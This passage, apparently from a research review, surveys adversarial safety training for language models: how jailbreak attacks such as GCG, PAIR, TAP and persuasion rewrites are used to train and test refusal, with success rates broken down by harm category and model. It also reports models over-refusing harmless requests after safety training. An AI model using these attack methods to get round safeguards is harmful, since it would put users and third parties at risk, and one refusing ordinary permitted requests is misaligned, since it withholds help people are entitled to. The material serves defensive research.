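GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. Generating eight new attacks for each of 500 training steps, or 4,000 in total, would have taken more than 1,300 hours on a single processor. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each step, they drew eight, improved each with five more rounds of GCG, and updated the model. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The whole run took 16 hours on eight processors.

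The model learned from the sum of three losses:

total loss = away loss + toward loss + conversation loss

away loss = −ln(1 − probability of the target text)

toward loss = −ln(probability of a fixed refusal)

The away loss makes the compliant phrase less likely, the toward loss makes the refusal more likely, and the conversation loss uses ordinary chat data to keep the model useful. The formula has no term for the kind of harm and no judge, so a compliant opening counts the same whether the request is for an insult or a weapon. The away loss is 2.3 when the target text has a probability of 90% and 0.1 when it has a probability of 10%, so attacks that are close to working dominate the away loss.

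The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model. PAIR and TAP are attacks in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language. Each cell gives the attack success rate for Zephyr and then for R2D2.

| Attack | Standard requests | Requests with background material | Copyright requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 83.0% → 1.0% | 86.0% → 48.0% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
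| GCG | 90.5% → 0.0% | 90.0% → 21.0% | 7.0% → 1.0% |
| PAIR | 70.0% → 57.5% | 85.0% → 67.0% | 10.0% → 10.0% |
| TAP | 83.0% → 76.5% | 91.0% → 78.0% | 9.0% → 12.0% |

R2D2 defended much better against GCG, the attack it had trained on, than against PAIR or TAP. Across all requests, GCG's success rate fell from 69.5% to 5.5%, while PAIR's fell only from 58.8% to 48.0% and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need to include several different attacks.

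The type of request mattered too. Even without any disguise, R2D2 answered almost half of the requests that came with background material, compared with 1% of the standard ones. The copyright figures are harder to interpret. The apparent rise under TAP is only three more successes out of 100 requests, and the stricter copyright test keeps all the copyright rates low.

The comparison probably makes R2D2's training look better than it was, because Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful output. Any refusal training would have improved on Zephyr somewhat. The large difference between GCG and the two rewriting attacks is more informative, since both results come from the same pair of models.

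Later methods try to widen the range of training attacks or reduce the computation they need. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes several. One is continuous adversarial training, which changes the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model instead of searching for new text. MixAT combines these changes with text attacks, and DAT applies them to prompts from a text-generating diffusion model. DAT takes its harmful requests from HarmBench's training set, so the mix of harms in that set still influences what the defender trains on.

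### Average and maximum training on images

Image recognition researchers have compared merging rules much more directly. An attacker can make an image classifier give the wrong label by changing a picture slightly. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel, but each only slightly. An ℓ1 attack limits the total change, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. An ℓ2 attack limits the sum of the squared changes and falls between the two.

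Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, attacked each training image in several ways and combined the losses by one of two rules:

average loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) ÷ n

maximum loss = the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ

Each L is the classifier's loss on the same image after a different attack. The average rule trains the classifier on every altered version, while the maximum rule trains it only on the version with the highest loss.

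They tested both rules on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, using ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. The middle column below gives accuracy when the attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

| Training | Accuracy against the worse attack | Average accuracy over both attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Maximum loss | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 68.6% |

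The last row comes from classifiers that were each trained against one attack. They reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1, and a single classifier would match both if there were no trade-off. Combined training fell a few points short but did much better than training against only one attack. The classifier trained only on ℓ∞ attacks got 16.4% when the attacker could also use ℓ1.

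On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, classifiers trained against all three attacks at once reached only about 50% accuracy under attack. They had learned to block the gradient information that the training attacks relied on, so they seemed robust until the researchers tried attacks that didn't use gradients.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that a trade-off is sometimes unavoidable. Their proof uses an artificial task with two classes. Each example has one strong feature that usually matches its class, and many weak features that each lean slightly towards it. An ℓ∞ attack can make all the weak features lean the other way, and an ℓ1 attack can reverse the strong one.

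A plus example after the ℓ∞ attack has exactly the same statistical distribution as a minus example after the ℓ1 attack. In both, the strong feature usually indicates plus and the weak ones lean towards minus. No classifier can tell the two apart, so it loses as much accuracy on one as it gains on the other. Its error rate, averaged over both attacks, is at least 1/2, no better than answering "plus" every time. Real images are much less regular than this, so the proof shows only that such conflicts can exist.

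The choice between the two rules proved unreliable. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) trained classifiers against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks and measured accuracy against the worst of the three for each image.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| Maximum loss | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 58.4% | 47.0% |

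The maximum rule directly targets the quantity in the table, but it did worse than the average rule on CIFAR10. Maini and colleagues think training got stuck in a poor solution. Robustness also varied between attack types. On MNIST, the classifier trained on the average loss was right 65.2% of the time under ℓ∞ attacks and 39.2% under ℓ1 attacks.

Their own method, multi steepest descent, builds a single attack in steps, trying a small change of each type at every step and keeping the most damaging one. This improved the results more than switching between the average and the maximum did, which suggests that a good merging rule is of limited use if the attacks it combines are weak. The method was also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of the settings they tried gave more than 50% accuracy, while only 10% of the settings for the maximum rule gave more than 40%.

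*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. The field had improved average robustness across attacks, but every classifier did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

More recent work has focused on choosing which attack to train on next. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) considered 21 attack types, including fog, blur and image compression. They first fine-tuned a classifier on individual types and measured how its accuracy against the others changed. The changes added up to a net loss of 0.355. Training against ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks helped against most of the other types, but training against most of the other types weakened the classifier against these three.

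Some attacks produce much larger losses than others and can dominate an average. One method therefore tracks the logarithm of each loss, so that halving a small loss counts as much as halving a large one. It trains on one attack type at a time, favouring types that have recently improved the defender against that type or others, and occasionally tries neglected types. Developers can still weight each type by importance.

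On CIFAR10, this method reached a weighted average accuracy of 51.8%, compared with 51.5% for averaging all the losses and 51.4% for choosing attacks at random. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The method had a clearer advantage in speed, training in about 40 minutes instead of the 13 hours needed for averaging. Going through the attacks in a fixed order did noticeably worse on a set of street-number photographs, at 53.0% compared with 57.8%. This might be a reason to mix harms throughout training instead of finishing one before starting the next.

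Some of these papers measure combined robustness differently. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union" robustness as the average of the accuracies against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, whereas Maini and colleagues count an image only if the classifier withstands every attack on it. A classifier with accuracies of 70% and 30% would score 50% by the first definition and at most 30% by the second. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training on several attack types, redesigned losses, larger models and ensembles, and finds that the gains remain limited.

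These results don't apply directly to toxicity, weapons, copyright and privacy. ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are ways of altering an input, so their closest equivalents in a language model are styles of attack such as GCG and PAIR. R2D2's weakness against PAIR resembles the image results. The image attacks also all cause the same failure, a wrong label, so nobody has to weigh one type of error against another. As Mazeika and colleagues note, image attacks make small changes that preserve a picture's meaning, while someone attacking a chatbot can write anything.

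The proof that a trade-off is unavoidable doesn't apply to chatbots either. A chatbot can be safe against all four harms at once by refusing every request, whereas a classifier that gives every picture the same answer is often wrong. For chatbots, safety therefore conflicts mainly with usefulness.

### Refusing too much

A defender can lower a pooled harm score simply by refusing more requests. In the invented example, refusing half of all requests at random would cut the average attack success rate from 14% to 7%. Eliminating every successful privacy, copyright and weapons attack, while leaving toxicity alone, would cut it only to 10%. Unless training penalises needless refusals, random refusal scores better than fixing those three kinds of harm.

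Gupta and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Jailbreak-like" requests use role play or other elaborate framings but ask for something harmless.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Refusals of jailbreak-like harmless requests | Refusals of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
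| Hardest harmful prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest harmful prompts plus harmless ones | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful prompts plus harmless ones | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training only on harmful prompts gave the lowest attack success rate, but the model had largely learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak, and it refused almost a third of ordinary requests. The same amount of training on harmless prompts raised refusals of jailbreak-like requests to only 32.4%, so most of the increase came from the harmful data rather than fine-tuning in general.

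Adding one harmless jailbreak-like prompt for each harmful prompt removed much of the problem. Some attacks also started working again, as we would expect if part of the earlier robustness came from refusing indiscriminately.

The harmless prompts need to resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models learn to associate refusal with innocent wording that also appears in harmful prompts. Its method extracts that wording and uses it to write harmless training requests. In one set of experiments on Llama 2, adding general-purpose instructions from the Alpaca dataset sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while adding requests written with the extracted wording kept these refusals much lower and still improved safety. A higher ratio of harmless data may therefore achieve little if the data is too unlike the attacks. *Characterizing Model-Native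 Skills* (2026), for example, uses two harmless requests for each harmful one, but draws them from ordinary questions.

The wording of the safe answer also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided each refusal in safety data into a stock statement and an explanation of why the request is harmful. They found that the stock statements encouraged models to rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about photography. Training on the explanations alone reduced mistaken refusals and kept safety at a similar level. R2D2's toward loss, by contrast, trains the model to give one fixed refusal to every harmful request.

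Easy tests can miss how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) checks whether a model still answers requests such as how to bake a chocolate cake or change a car tyre. One request, about how to "kill" a Linux process, contains a threatening word, but most don't resemble an attack. In Gupta and colleagues' results, the refusal rate was 32% for plain requests and 84% for jailbreak-like ones, so a test made up only of plain requests would have missed the higher rate.

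When a training signal combines several harms, each probably needs its own harmless counterparts, such as chemistry homework for weapons, quotations from public-domain books for copyright, and questions about a company's phone number for privacy. If developers supplied counterparts only for toxicity, the model could keep refusing harmless requests related to the other harms without affecting its harm score.

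Developers also have to decide how many needless refusals they will accept for each attack they prevent. In the last two rows of the table, choosing the hardest harmful prompts instead of random ones stopped about three more attacks in every hundred. It also made the model refuse 19 more of every hundred harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

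## Whether a fix for one harm protects against another

The earlier arithmetic about repairs assumed that lowering the success rate for one harm leaves the others unchanged. That may be too pessimistic. If a model that learns to withhold insults also gets better at withholding weapons advice, a lopsided mix of training examples does much less damage. One way to measure this *transfer* is:

transfer = (rate before training − rate after training on other harms) ÷ (rate before training − rate after training that includes this harm)

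A value of 1 means that examples of the harm itself would have added nothing, and 0 means that training on other harms didn't help.

The next table applies this to the invented success rates, on the assumption that developers train only on toxicity and that training directly on any harm would cut that harm's success rate by 90%.

| Transfer from toxicity | Toxicity | Privacy | Copyright | Weapons |
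|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 5.5% | 2.75% | 0.55% |
| 0 | 4% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Even with a transfer of 0.5, privacy violations end up as the easiest harm to elicit. Real transfer values probably differ between harms, so training against toxicity could help a lot with weapons requests and do nothing to stop a model from copying novels.

### A shared mechanism for refusing

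Some of the evidence for transfer comes from models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text as it reads a prompt. A *direction* is a pattern of change in those numbers, in which some rise and others fall in fixed proportions.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Erasing the resulting direction from the activations mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. This worked in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

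The harmful instructions came from several general collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and one direction was enough for all of them. If every refusal passes through the same step, training on insults could strengthen that step for weapons requests too. But the model must also recognise that a request is harmful, and it could be much better at recognising some harms than others.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many smaller features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. In two chat models, they found one set of features for recognising harm and another for refusal. Suppressing the harm features also suppressed the refusal features. It lowered the probability that a reply would open with "I", as refusals often do, by 0.71 in one model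 and 0.37 in the other. Suppressing random features lowered that probability by 0.06 or less.

Yeo and colleagues compared seven categories of harm. A handful of features mattered for refusal in all seven, and suppressing these produced more harmful answers than suppressing the features specific to a category, even within that category. They suggest that the specific features represent concepts such as violence or drugs, which then activate the shared ones.

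Joad, Hawasly and colleagues later found more than one refusal direction in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). They calculated a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime, and others concerned questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost unrelated.

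Adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. At the strength Joad and colleagues used for Google's Gemma 2, each direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, but they report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. A sparse autoencoder again showed a core of shared features and a long tail of features for particular subjects or styles.

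Erasing the directions gave a less uniform result. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model no longer refused.

| Direction erased | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

So the direction for hate speech can trigger refusals of all sorts, but most refusals don't depend on it. This is consistent with a shared mechanism that any of several inputs can trigger. The single-direction figures need some caution, though. Joad and colleagues also write that erasing a direction based on general safety prompts caused safety refusals to collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% to 14% they report for the same direction on this set of prompts.

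Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, reduced one kind of refusal while leaving another largely in place. They compared requests for dangerous content with requests for Gemma 2 to reveal its hidden instructions. The model initially refused every request. Suppressing features associated with dangerous content cut refusals of dangerous requests to 55% and left refusals to reveal hidden instructions at 100%. Suppressing features associated with questions about the model itself cut refusals to reveal hidden instructions to 35% and left refusals of dangerous requests at 95%. With only 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference is large in both cases. Requests for hidden instructions are also closer to a privacy attack than most of the requests in these studies.

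In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 harm categories in three models and subtracted the part that matched a general harm direction, leaving what was specific to each category. They added this remainder to harmless prompts and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The remainders for hate and adult content had the largest effects in all three models, while the effect for privacy violations was small. The categories ranked very similarly across the models.

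Recognising harm did not always lead to refusal. In Qwen, the remainder for hate made the model judge a prompt harmful 61 percentage points more often but made it refuse only 1% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity made it judge a prompt harmful only 5 points more often but made it refuse 7% of the time. Training a model to recognise a harm might therefore not teach it to refuse.

Models also differ in what makes them refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two and on moral content more broadly in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

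### Training on one harm and testing on another

The studies of directions examine finished models. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test: they trained a model on one kind of harm and measured how it handled another. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 92% of the HarmBench requests they used.

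They trained each new version on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many subjects for some versions, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others. Two language models checked the harassment examples for anything about chemical or biological harm, and the illegal-acts examples for misinformation, so that each narrow version would be tested on one category that was missing from its training data.

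A larger model wrote the safe answers by following one of four sets of ethical principles, which gave four versions of each kind. The table shows the rate of harmful answers, averaged over the four versions.

| Test category | No safety training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 85.7% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 39.3% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
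| Cybercrime | 89.2% | 32.5% | 15.4% | 12.4% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 26.7% | 20.5% | 9.1% |

By the formula above, transfer was 0.67 from harassment to chemical and biological requests and 0.86 from illegal acts to misinformation. Both values are high for categories that the researchers chose because they had little in common. But the versions trained on harassment still gave harmful answers to chemical and biological requests almost four times as often as the versions trained on many subjects.

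Training on illegal acts seems to have protected completely against chemical and biological requests, but the test didn't fully separate the two kinds of harm. The researchers had not removed such requests from the illegal-acts examples, and the HarmBench category includes illegal drugs.

The reasoning in the safe answers also mattered. After training on illegal acts, the model gave harmful answers about misinformation 13% to 29% of the time, depending on the ethical principles used in that reasoning. The rate was highest with principles that required the model to defer to human authority.

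These results probably overstate the transfer developers could expect late in adversarial training. A model that has never refused anything may learn from almost any safety examples that it should refuse some requests. A defender that has been through several rounds has already learned this, and its remaining weaknesses may be more specific. Del Pinal and colleagues also used plain requests instead of disguised ones.

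An older experiment did use attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a defence that changes a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful text, so that it can't continue usefully. The researchers divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six, averaging the results over six attacks. Each model did well on its own category, but its protection against the others depended largely on how close they were to its training data. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities protected against more of the other harms than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

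If developers can train thoroughly on only a few of the categories in a pooled signal, a broad category may be a better choice than a narrow one with the same number of successful attacks. Toxicity is fairly narrow, and it is the harm the attacker in the invented example finds most easily.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) ran the test in reverse. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, they trained models to stop refusing one kind of request and measured what happened to the rest. These are the refusal rates for Mistral 7B:

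| Kind of request | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals removed | General safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| General safety | 94% | 64% | 36.6% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% |

Removing a model's cybersecurity refusals weakened its general safety refusals somewhat and had almost no effect on other categories. Removing general safety refusals weakened nearly all the other categories except toxicity. In a Qwen model, removing cybersecurity refusals again did limited damage, but removing general safety refusals cut toxicity refusals from 100% to 71%. Toxicity therefore appeared independent of general safety in the first model but not in Qwen.

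In Mistral, the researchers also found that activations for the cybersecurity examples overlapped mostly with those for general safety, while activations for general safety overlapped with those for every category. This overlap matches the pattern of damage from the two interventions, but two are too few to establish a rule. Developers could use a similar comparison to guess which harms a planned round of training will miss. However, repair may not spread in the same way as damage. Disabling a shared refusal step affects every harm that uses it, but strengthening that step can't help when the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful.

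### Uneven protection within one category

Protection against one attack can fail to transfer fully to another, even when both count as the same harm. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this the Selective Safety Trap, in which a model resists hateful requests about some groups of people but complies with similar requests about others.

The prompts were built from hate speech about 16 minority groups, taken from existing English and Portuguese collections. A language model placed each text in one of 21 kinds of scenario and disguised it with one of four attack strategies. This produced 43,961 prompts, about 2,000 for each group in each language. Running them on 14 models gave 615,454 pairs of prompts and responses. Three language models voted on whether each response was harmful, and their verdicts matched human labels 90.5% of the time on a sample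 of 2,112.

Brito and colleagues report that a single model's *defence rate* (1 minus the attack success rate) differed by up to 42% depending on the group attacked. In English, the average defence rate for attacks on Black people was 12.3 percentage points above the mean, while the rate for attacks on disabled people was 8.1 points below it. In Portuguese, the rates for the same two groups were 4.9 points above the mean and 4.1 points below it.

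Larger models often protected different groups less evenly. The overall defence rate was 2% for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and 16% for one with 32 billion. The larger model's rate was 31% for Black people but only 7% for people with mental disabilities and 8% for people with physical disabilities. The smaller model could hardly have had a large gap, since its overall rate was so low. Size alone doesn't determine the pattern, because a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters had a defence rate of 36% and a slightly smaller spread between groups than the large Qwen model.

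Brito and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised safeguards for particular groups. This is plausible, but their comparison can't confirm it because the developers' training data is unknown. The original hate speech also differs from group to group, so some of it may have been more explicit and easier to recognise. The attack strategy mattered about as much as the target. Average defence rates in English ranged from 39% for prompts in unusual formats or languages to 7% for prompts that presented the hate speech as an exercise in logic.

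The researchers then tested transfer by training the small Llama model on preference pairs. The rejected answer in each pair was one of the model's own harmful responses, and the preferred answer was a refusal by Google's Gemini. They left out every prompt about Native Americans, and the defence rate on about 2,000 of those prompts rose from 32% to 73%. In a separate run, they left out the logic strategy, and the defence rate against it rose from 6% to 39%.

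Both are substantial improvements on something the model had not seen in training. However, the researchers did not test the model on harmless prompts, so some of the increase could have come from it refusing more of everything, as happened when Gupta and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts.

The result is also much weaker evidence that protection transfers between unlike harms. The training data still contained hate speech about many other groups, with the same scenarios and attack strategies, written by the same language model. The trained model only had to apply a judgement it had already learned to a new group. That training would not teach it to tell dangerous chemistry from harmless chemistry, or to notice that it was reciting a novel. Transfer was weaker when the researchers withheld an attack strategy instead of a group, even though the harm was still hate speech.

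### When the request looks harmless

Every experiment described so far used requests that a reader could recognise as harmful, or at least as improper. But a model can regurgitate training text or leak personal data without such a request. DeepMind's 2022 attacker drew out copied training text with questions meant to provoke offensive replies, and two of the commercial models in the book-extraction study recited book text when simply asked. Strengthening a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to help if the request doesn't seem harmful.

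Safety training also doesn't necessarily remove what a model has memorised. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu and Mireshghallah found that further training on an ordinary writing task could make a model reproduce long passages of copyrighted books.

The two meanings of "privacy" matter again here. Park and colleagues' privacy examples include a request for help secretly copying a colleague's files, which resembles other requests for help with wrongdoing. The small effect of the privacy remainder suggests that models recognise such requests mostly by what they share with other harms, so training on those harms may well help. But this is little evidence of whether a chatbot will give out a stranger's phone number in reply to an innocent question. Mushtaq and colleagues measured a drop in privacy refusals, which shows only that the model became more willing to comply with requests. They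 did not check whether it revealed more memorised data.

There is even less evidence on copyright. Del Pinal and colleagues left HarmBench's copyright requests out of their test because even the models they had trained on many subjects did badly on them, as did some larger models with full safety training. They think this is most likely because their training data had no good copyright examples. If so, safety training on other subjects did not transfer to copyright. But they give no figures, and their judge had no protected texts to compare the answers with.

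The copyright scores that Mazeika and colleagues report for R2D2 don't settle the question either, because the comparison model's rate was already too low for much improvement to show.

No published experiment appears to train a model on toxicity or weapons and then measure regurgitation or leaked personal data. Such an experiment would need passages that the model has been shown to recite before training, since otherwise a low score afterwards might only reflect poor recall. It would have to include both innocent-looking and suspicious requests for those passages. It would also need a second model trained directly on copyright or privacy failures, for the comparison in the transfer formula, and harmless requests to show whether either model had stopped answering altogether.

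## Measured differences in robustness between harm categories

Tests of finished models have found large gaps in robustness between kinds of harm. These tests seldom show what causes the gaps, because most developers don't publish the rewards they train on. The reward formula for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small open model from Alibaba, is public, however, and other researchers have compared the model's resistance to each kind of harm before and after training.

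### One verdict for eight harms

The Qwen Team (2025) describes the training in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The judge was Qwen3Guard, a language model that classifies answers under a policy with eight kinds of harmful output: violence (including weapons), non-violent crime (including hacking), sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts (including insults and hate speech), political falsehoods, and copyright violations. A second model scored how helpful each answer was. With that score written as h, the reward was:

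| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe, or preceded by unsafe reasoning | h or −10, whichever is lower |
| Refusal | h or −5, whichever is lower |
| Anything else | h |

The reward merges harms within a response. Qwen3Guard also labels the kind of harm it finds, but the reward does not depend on that label, so an insult and a set of weapons instructions can each earn at most −10. Refusals lose reward too, even though every training request was harmful. The model earns the most reward when its response is safe and still useful to the user.

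The training requests came from WildJailbreak, which has no category for weapons. The Qwen team generated eight answers to each request and dropped requests whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. That left 13,700 requests for the mode in which the model reasons before answering and 6,700 for the mode in which it doesn't. If the model rarely gives unsafe answers about a harm, a filter like this removes most requests about it. The team does not report the mix of harms in the remaining requests.

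Pooled across harm categories, the results show that the training worked. In the mode without reasoning, the share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 98.1% according to one judge and from 47.5% to 86.5% according to another, while the refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 5.3%. A version trained on the safety verdict alone scored close to 100% for safety by refusing 97% of the time.

### The cost of an attack

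*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attack needs, in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations), and breaks the results down by harm. It uses this measure because two models can have the same attack success rate even if attacks succeed on the first attempt against one and only after nine failed attempts against the other.

Their cheapest attack wraps a request in one of eight ready-made templates, chosen at random. Each attempt costs roughly:

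2 × (target's parameters) × (length of its answer) + 2 × (judge's parameters) × (length of the text it reads)

The attack on each request continues until the judge marks an answer unsafe or ten attempts fail. The main measure is the average computation spent per request by the time half the requests have produced an unsafe answer.

The judge has 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the target, and it reads the request as well as the answer. By this formula, judging an answer takes more compute than producing it. A human attacker who can see whether an attack has worked wouldn't need the judge, so the measure is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much compute a real attack would take.

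The table compares the model before and after safety training, using HarmBench requests without the copyright category.

| Attack | TFLOPs to reach 50% success, before → after | Success within ten attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.2 → 24.5 | 86% → 83% |
| PAIR | 31.3 → 44.8 | 98% → 75% |
| GCG | Never reached → 189.0 | 36% → 67% |

Training increased the effort required for template attacks by only about 16%, and it made GCG much more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the GCG result to training on natural-language prompts, which look nothing like GCG's strings of characters. That would explain why training didn't protect the model against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. The penalty for refusing may have contributed, since GCG is designed to make a model begin its response with an agreeable phrase.

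The differences between harm categories were larger. Under template attacks, the trained model was about five times as hard to break on harassment and bullying as on cybercrime. Training improved robustness most for harassment, misinformation and a general harm category.

Some harms became easier to exploit on a second measure, an attacker's success per unit of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues name cybercrime and illegal activities in both the text and the caption of the relevant figure, but the third category they name is chemical and biological harm in the text and misinformation in the caption. The caption may be wrong, because the text also lists misinformation among the largest gains, but this is unclear from the paper.

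The test was repeated on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests, some taken from HarmBench, in ten categories. Breaking the trained model took the least effort on privacy and about three times as much on expert advice. Privacy was also among the categories that became easier to exploit, along with fraud, malware and government decision-making. With so few requests in each category, the exact ratios are uncertain. The test used a general safety judge, so it measured whether the model would help with privacy violations, not whether it leaked memorised data.

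These results come closest to showing what training on a merged signal does, because the reward is known and the comparison starts from the same model. Training on a single verdict can improve the total while some harm categories improve less than others. The results don't establish that merging caused this difference, because nobody trained a second copy of the model with a different rule for combining harms.

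The choice of judge may also explain some of the difference. In the test, an answer counted as safe only if it gave no harmful details or addressed a clearly innocent reading of the request. But the training reward discouraged refusals, which encouraged the model to offer related information instead. Qwen3Guard might rate a general explanation of how a computer attack works as safe while the test judge might not, and requests for insults leave less room for such partial answers.

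### Three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested three much more capable models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The test set contained 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories.

All three models were tested with two attacks. The first, TAP, uses an attacker model to search a tree of possible prompts, choosing which branches to pursue based on the target's replies. The second rewrites each request once using a persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority, without any feedback from the target. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

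Across both attacks, the success rate was 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. The next table gives the rates for six harm categories, with tree search first and persuasion second.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 18.6% / 2.9% | 10.2% / 0.1% | 5.5% / 4.6% |
| Criminal and economic | 11.5% / 4.9% | 2.9% / 0.5% | 11.3% / 15.7% |
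| Cybersecurity | 11.4% / 7.0% | 0.6% / 0.0% | 1.1% / 1.2% |
| Ethical and social, including hate speech | 8.0% / 2.9% | 8.2% / 0.6% | 13.9% / 11.3% |
| Privacy | 4.8% / 1.2% | 1.2% / 0.0% | 1.2% / 1.0% |
| Intellectual property | 3.3% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 4.9% / 5.3% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, child-safety failures under tree search fell by almost half, while criminal and economic failures under persuasion rose about thirtyfold. But persuasion also became more effective on child safety, so with the two attacks combined, the child-safety failure rate fell only from 5.15% to 5.02%.

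The models also had different weak points within categories. Opus 4.8 failed on 21.9% of attempts involving exploit development, while neither Fable model failed on any. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. Fable 5, the most robust model overall, was the worst of the three on misinformation, failing on 21.7% of attempts.

A pooled rate also depends on how many requests each category contains. Intellectual property has about 300 requests and a category for advice and decision-making has about 1,600, so the second counts for roughly five times as much. Giving the ten categories equal weight changes the three rates to about 5.6%, 2.5% and 7.3%. The ranking stays the same, but it would change if cybersecurity had most of the weight, because Fable 5.1 did far better than Opus 4.8 in that category.

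Privacy failures, which include both leaking data and helping to track or expose people, were rare in both Fable models. Intellectual-property failures rose from 3 for Fable 5 to 31 for Fable 5.1, out of about 600 attempts on each. That category covers copyright, trademarks, trade secrets and imitation of a person's style. The judges had no protected texts for comparison. HarmBench counts only actual copying, and applying that rule could give quite different results. Weapons have no separate category.

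### Changes in the attacker and the safeguards

Franco tested Fable 5.1 months after Fable 5 and with a different attacker, replacing a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a newer 27-billion-parameter one. If the newer model writes more persuasive prompts, that alone would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than Fable 5.

The scorer also changed for tree search. It guides the search and selects which answers go to the five judges, so the measured rate of child-safety failures would fall if the new scorer missed more of them. This makes the drop in those failures less certain. For persuasion, the scorer stayed the same, so the attacker is the main source of doubt about the rise in criminal and economic failures.

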